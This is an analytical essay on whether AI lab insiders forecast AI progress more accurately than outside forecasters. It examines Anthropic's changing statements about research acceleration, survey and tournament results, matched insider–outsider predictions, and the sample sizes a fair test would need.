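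The 2025 trial would normally be a reason to heavily discount the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported. Cotra's calculation makes that figure more believable but can't confirm it, because small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. Either way, Anthropic's April estimate now looks wrong. It implies that if the company's pace had really doubled by October, mostly because of AI, its staff would have been working about 40 times as fast, but even their own reports put the speed-up at only 12-fold.

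### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study. METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on what was missing. It could also share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed most of the key evidence because publishing it could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since details of how a lab improves its models would help its competitors.

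Outsiders therefore can't check the most important parts of the argument, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. The missing evidence may not have settled the matter anyway, because METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them.

The published part shows one clear advantage of being an insider. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. That explanation doesn't fit when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic had all of those scores, but it couldn't determine from them alone whether it had crossed its own threshold.

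### Met by expectation

Anthropic's official position changed within days of METR's report.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| April | AI is "well short" of doubling overall progress |
| August | Public report: research is faster, but not yet by a factor of two |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus: it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | The new Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
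| 10 November | Second amendment: it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are consistent. The first concerns one model, while Anthropic based the second on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that a lab might reasonably decide this way because benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier, so a company that waited for them to prove a doubling would act too late.

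The type of document may also partly explain the change in tone. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a company has good legal reasons to overstate a risk in a prospectus rather than leave it out. Anthropic had less reason to do this in the August report.

Anthropic based its decision on an expectation, so the decision is partly a forecast. Nobody outside the company can score the forecast because Anthropic didn't name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. METR saw some of the company's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic removed them from the published study.

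In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this kind of delay had already occurred.

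## Insiders compared with outside forecasters

Labs rarely publish their staff's probability forecasts, so it is hard to tell whether insiders' access improves their calibration. No published study seems to include probabilities from both lab staff and outsiders on questions whose answers are now known. The next best evidence is outsiders' forecasts, a few surveys that include lab staff, and loose comparisons between public statements.

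### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, insiders and outsiders would give probabilities for the same question on the same date, under the same resolution criteria.

The date of a forecast matters because an insider's advantage can disappear within a day. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 that included FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was 2% until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24%. Someone at OpenAI who knew o3's score could have made a much better forecast than anyone else until the company announced it.

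Probabilities matter because words like "likely" don't show how much two forecasters disagree. Suppose an insider calls an event likely, an outsider calls it unlikely, and it happens. The insider's logarithmic score is better by 0.3 bits if they meant 55% and 45%, but by 4.2 bits if they meant 95% and 5%.

A fairer comparison would also match individual insiders with individual outside forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Comparing one chief executive with the median of several hundred people therefore favours the crowd, regardless of what the executive knows.

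### Outsiders' forecasts for 2025

The survey Epoch AI reviewed had 421 participants, whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they were much more optimistic about AI than most outsiders.

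| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small programming repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
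| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact. The largest error in dollar terms was on revenue, partly because the survey gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The labs knew the true figure, about $6.4 billion. But threefold growth, the top of the range that many participants cited, would have raised that to only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so an insider would also have needed to foresee unusual growth.

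The participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three levels rose, so the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

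Epoch AI thinks the participants missed the biological result mostly because they underestimated how much models could help non-experts. They may also have underestimated OpenAI's caution, since the company raised the level as a precaution. Epoch AI finds no significant difference in accuracy between participants who expect human-level AI sooner and those who expect it later, but it doesn't compare them by employer.

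### AI 2027 and the State of AI Report

*AI 2027* has also graded its own predictions by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed in its scenario. For example, if the scenario reaches some level after six months and the real world takes nine, progress is at 67% of the predicted pace.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted overall. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the forecasters prefer to average the categories. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. Their prediction of $18 billion for OpenAI's revenue was slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. They also expected the leading lab to be three to nine months ahead of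 its rivals, but later judged the lead to be two months at most.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a higher pace, between 70% and 90%. It also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase may not come entirely from faster progress. It counted most of the scenario's mid-2026 section on China as a miss, because China had not brought its AI projects together.

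The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has been both an outsider and an insider. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years that held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that OpenAI hired him a year later, which limited how much he could speculate publicly. The sequel he had promised didn't appear until after he left in 2024. His public record therefore has a gap during the years when he had the most access, the period a comparison would need.

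The State of AI Report has a longer record. Of the 69 forecasts it has graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a 48% success rate if only full hits count. An analysis of its forecasts up to 2024, which gave half credit for partial hits, scored it at 75% on what companies would do and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The report attaches no probabilities to its forecasts, so nobody can measure its calibration. Its record also covers only one team, so it doesn't compare insiders with outsiders.

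### Experts and superforecasters

The 2022 tournament compared experts in each subject with superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of the four AI questions the Forecasting Research Institute highlights.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
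|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts led by a large margin, an average of 1.5 bits per question. But all four outcomes came from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so forecasting them better is closer to one success than to four. Over all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

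This is some evidence that knowing a field helps in forecasting it. It doesn't show that working at a lab helps, because the experts' advantage could have come from published research, and the institute gives no separate results for lab staff.

By 2026 the difference between experts and superforecasters had mostly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In April and May, it asked them to predict the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. By September, Naam calculated from METR's chart that the figure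 had reached nearly 27 hours, about eight times what either group had expected for December.

Some disagreements won't be settled for years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot study in which eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both computing power and better methods. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to assume that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

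If progress triples in speed, the experts will beat the superforecasters by 1.3 bits, and if it doesn't, they will lose by only 0.2 bits. The sample was tiny. METR chose the experts for their experience in AI research or forecasting and did not report results by employer.

### Surveys that include lab staff

On the institute's monthly panel, 20 of the 76 industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20.

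This is weak evidence that lab staff think like everyone else, because the published comparison includes them in a larger industry group. If the 20 lab staff gave an event an average chance of 40% and the other 56 members gave it 20%, the group's average would be about 25%, and comparing that average with the economists' could easily miss the lab staff's higher estimate.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* comes closer to a fair test because it compares employees of AI companies, as a separate group, with academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year. However, access to a lab's models should help least in forecasting growth, which depends on the whole economy, and nobody can score forecasts for 2030 yet.

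Lab leaders have predicted much faster AI progress than the experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The paper contrasts the leaders' forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029 with the panel's view of a "rapid" scenario for 2030. It originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose it in 2030 as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose it would give the same answer as one who was very unsure. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

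In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and a 25% chance that, if this happened, it would happen by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that AGI would "probably" be developed by January 2029. The definitions differ, but Altman and the panel can't both be well calibrated.

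### Matched cases

The table compares insiders' public statements with outsiders' views on roughly the same questions. Several pairs match only loosely, and few of the statements included probabilities.

| Question | Insiders | Outsiders | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of all code by September 2025 | Amodei: 90% | Krishna: 20–30% | Outsider |
| AI's share of Anthropic's merged code by September 2025 | Amodei: 90%, on his later reading | Greenblatt: less than that | Outsider |
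| AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Musk: probably | Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies: AI would fail most of a list of hard tasks | Outsider |
| OpenAI's High risk level for biology in 2025 | OpenAI: "on the cusp" | Survey median: 30% | Insider, though OpenAI set the level |
| Length of METR's tasks that AI completes by late 2026 | Altman: several days | Greenblatt: about two working days | Insider, narrowly |
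| Eight-hour tasks by mid-2026 | Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic: yes | Greenblatt: about 7.5 hours | Even |
| Speed-up of research engineers in 2026 | Fivefold by September, implied by Anthropic's date for powerful AI | Greenblatt: about 1.75-fold by December | Insider, probably, at Anthropic |
| Length of real lab tasks that AI completes in late 2026 | Many months, implied by the same date | Greenblatt: almost a day | Outsider |
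| Staff speed-up needed to double Anthropic's progress | Anthropic: 40-fold | Greenblatt: 5.3-fold | Outsider, probably |
| OpenAI's support for its alignment team | Leike: could get more than 20% of compute | Podcast listener: sceptical | Outsider |
| Misuse of GPT-2 soon after release | OpenAI's team: significant | Many academics: overblown | Outsider |
| Powerful AI by early 2027 | Anthropic: expected | Greenblatt: 6% | Open |

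Outsiders were closer in seven cases and insiders in three. If each result were a coin flip, outsiders would be closer in at least seven of the ten about 17% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases aren't independent. Two of the cases where outsiders were closer involve Amodei's forecast about code, and one case on each side involves Anthropic's date for powerful AI.

Greenblatt also appears in seven of the 12 rows, because he published unusually specific forecasts about the labs. He may be a better forecaster than most people, inside or outside a lab. The labs might look much better in a table that used the 2022 superforecasters as the outsiders, since those superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance.

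The forecast of eight-hour tasks suggests that inside access made little difference in some cases. Greenblatt projected 16 hours at the end of 2026, and Taylor quotes him as expecting a doubling about every 170 days, which implies roughly 7.5 hours at mid-year. That is close to Schrittwieser's eight hours, if Schrittwieser also meant a 50% success rate. METR's estimate passed both figures in February.

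### Where an insider's advantage should appear

If access to internal information helps, insiders should outperform outside forecasters most on short-term forecasts, on quantities their company measures, and on products it controls. Their advantage should be smaller on forecasts several years out and on outcomes that depend on the public.

The shortest-term forecasts fit this well. People bet on AI release dates on prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a rough probability. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts that bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them.

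OpenAI later fired an employee who it concluded had used confidential information for bets of this sort, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which also mentions 77 suspicious positions held in 60 accounts. But these cases don't give a success rate, because people only become suspicious of bets that win and wouldn't notice if staff also lost money on releases that their company delayed at the last minute.

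Being able to measure something can help insiders predict it, even when it depends on the public. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that a Google engineer allegedly bet on what people were searching for on Google, which only the company could see in detail. The engineer has asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

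OpenAI's accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss also fits, as do the warnings labs gave a few months before announcing that a model might have crossed a danger threshold. So does OpenAI's research intern, which the company promised 11 months ahead and could direct its own staff to build. But OpenAI's employees badly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT, and the company didn't foresee much of the misuse of GPT-3, both of which depended on what the public chose to do.

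Competitors' behaviour should also be hard for insiders to predict. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions and finds three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. One essay isn't much evidence, but its author's time at OpenAI could have revealed little about what other companies would give away.

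The main exception is Amodei's forecast about code, which failed even though it was short-range and, on his later reading, about his own company.

The pattern may arise simply because some topics are easier for everyone to predict. The State of AI Report, which is written outside the companies it covers, is also much more accurate about companies than about geopolitics. To show that access helps, insiders would have to outperform outsiders by a wider margin on company questions than on political ones. The existing evidence mostly shows which topics insiders predict well, not how much better they do than outsiders.

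### What incentives would predict

The rival explanation is that insiders know more than outsiders, but what they say in public depends on what their company needs. If insiders only lack information, their errors should go in both directions and grow with time, whereas incentives should produce errors that favour the speaker's company, even on facts the speaker could look up.

This second pattern fits both Amodei's high figures for Claude's share of Anthropic's code and the company's public understatement of its research speed-up, since each suited the company at the time. OpenAI's guesses about how many people would use ChatGPT were far too low, but they were private, so OpenAI had no reason to use them to impress customers.

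AI company employees answered the survey much as other groups did. This is also evidence against the idea that unreleased models justified their leaders' forecasts, since employees who used the same models should have been unusually optimistic too. According to Greenblatt, few Anthropic employees seemed to share their leaders' date for powerful AI. However, the survey asked about the economy, and even people who expect very capable AI may expect it to affect the economy slowly.

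Sincere optimism would produce many of the same errors as incentives. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to start an AI company, and they would probably make bold forecasts even if they had nothing to sell. Optimism doesn't easily explain why Anthropic was so reluctant to say that its research might have doubled in speed, since an optimist should have been glad to say so. But that is only one case, and honest caution about a poor measurement could also explain the reluctance.

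Outsiders have incentives too, since striking forecasts attract readers and critics of AI companies have reputations to protect. Their errors have gone in both directions. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, while Cotra's forecasts for 2026 look too slow. In January, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks during the year and about a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. By 13 August, AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had predicted, according to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

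Even so, Cotra may turn out to be well calibrated on these tasks. Her ten probabilities add up to five expected successes by December. By mid-August, AI had clearly beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Two other tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper and making a simple story game, were arguably within reach. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

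The result of a comparison can therefore depend on the year. An executive who always expects very fast progress would have looked overconfident in 2025 and better informed in 2026, without becoming more skilled. A fair test would need questions from several years, including some on which optimists should expect a low number.

### How many forecasts a test would need

Suppose insiders' forecasts come true 70% of the time and outsiders' 60%, on questions of equal difficulty. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. The usual approximation for the number of forecasts in each group is

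n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.7 and 0.6, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

With only 12 forecasts per group, the outsiders would match or beat the insiders 38% of the time, despite being worse forecasters. That sample would be large enough to reliably detect only a very large difference in accuracy, such as 90% against 40%. At the rate the State of AI Report has graded its forecasts since 2018, collecting 353 forecasts would take about 40 years.

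Fewer questions would be needed if the forecasts were given as probabilities, especially if both groups answered the same questions, because some of the luck would then affect both equally. Suppose insiders lead by an average of 0.2 bits per question, with a standard deviation of 0.8 bits across questions. Then (2.8 × 0.8 / 0.2)², or about 125 questions, would be enough. The questions would have to be fairly independent, though, and 125 questions about whether AI will improve quickly could all depend on the same few breakthroughs.

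The Forecasting Research Institute could eventually run this test with its panel. The panel's first three surveys included about 68 forecasts on AI progress (408 comparisons across six pairs of groups). At that rate, the total would pass 125 after six surveys and 353 after 16, and *Introducing LEAP* says the surveys will continue monthly through 2028. Many of the questions won't have answers until 2030 or later, and the panel's 20 members from five companies are a small sample of lab staff. But those 20 answer the same surveys as everyone else, so the institute could publish their accuracy separately without asking any lab to reveal its secrets.
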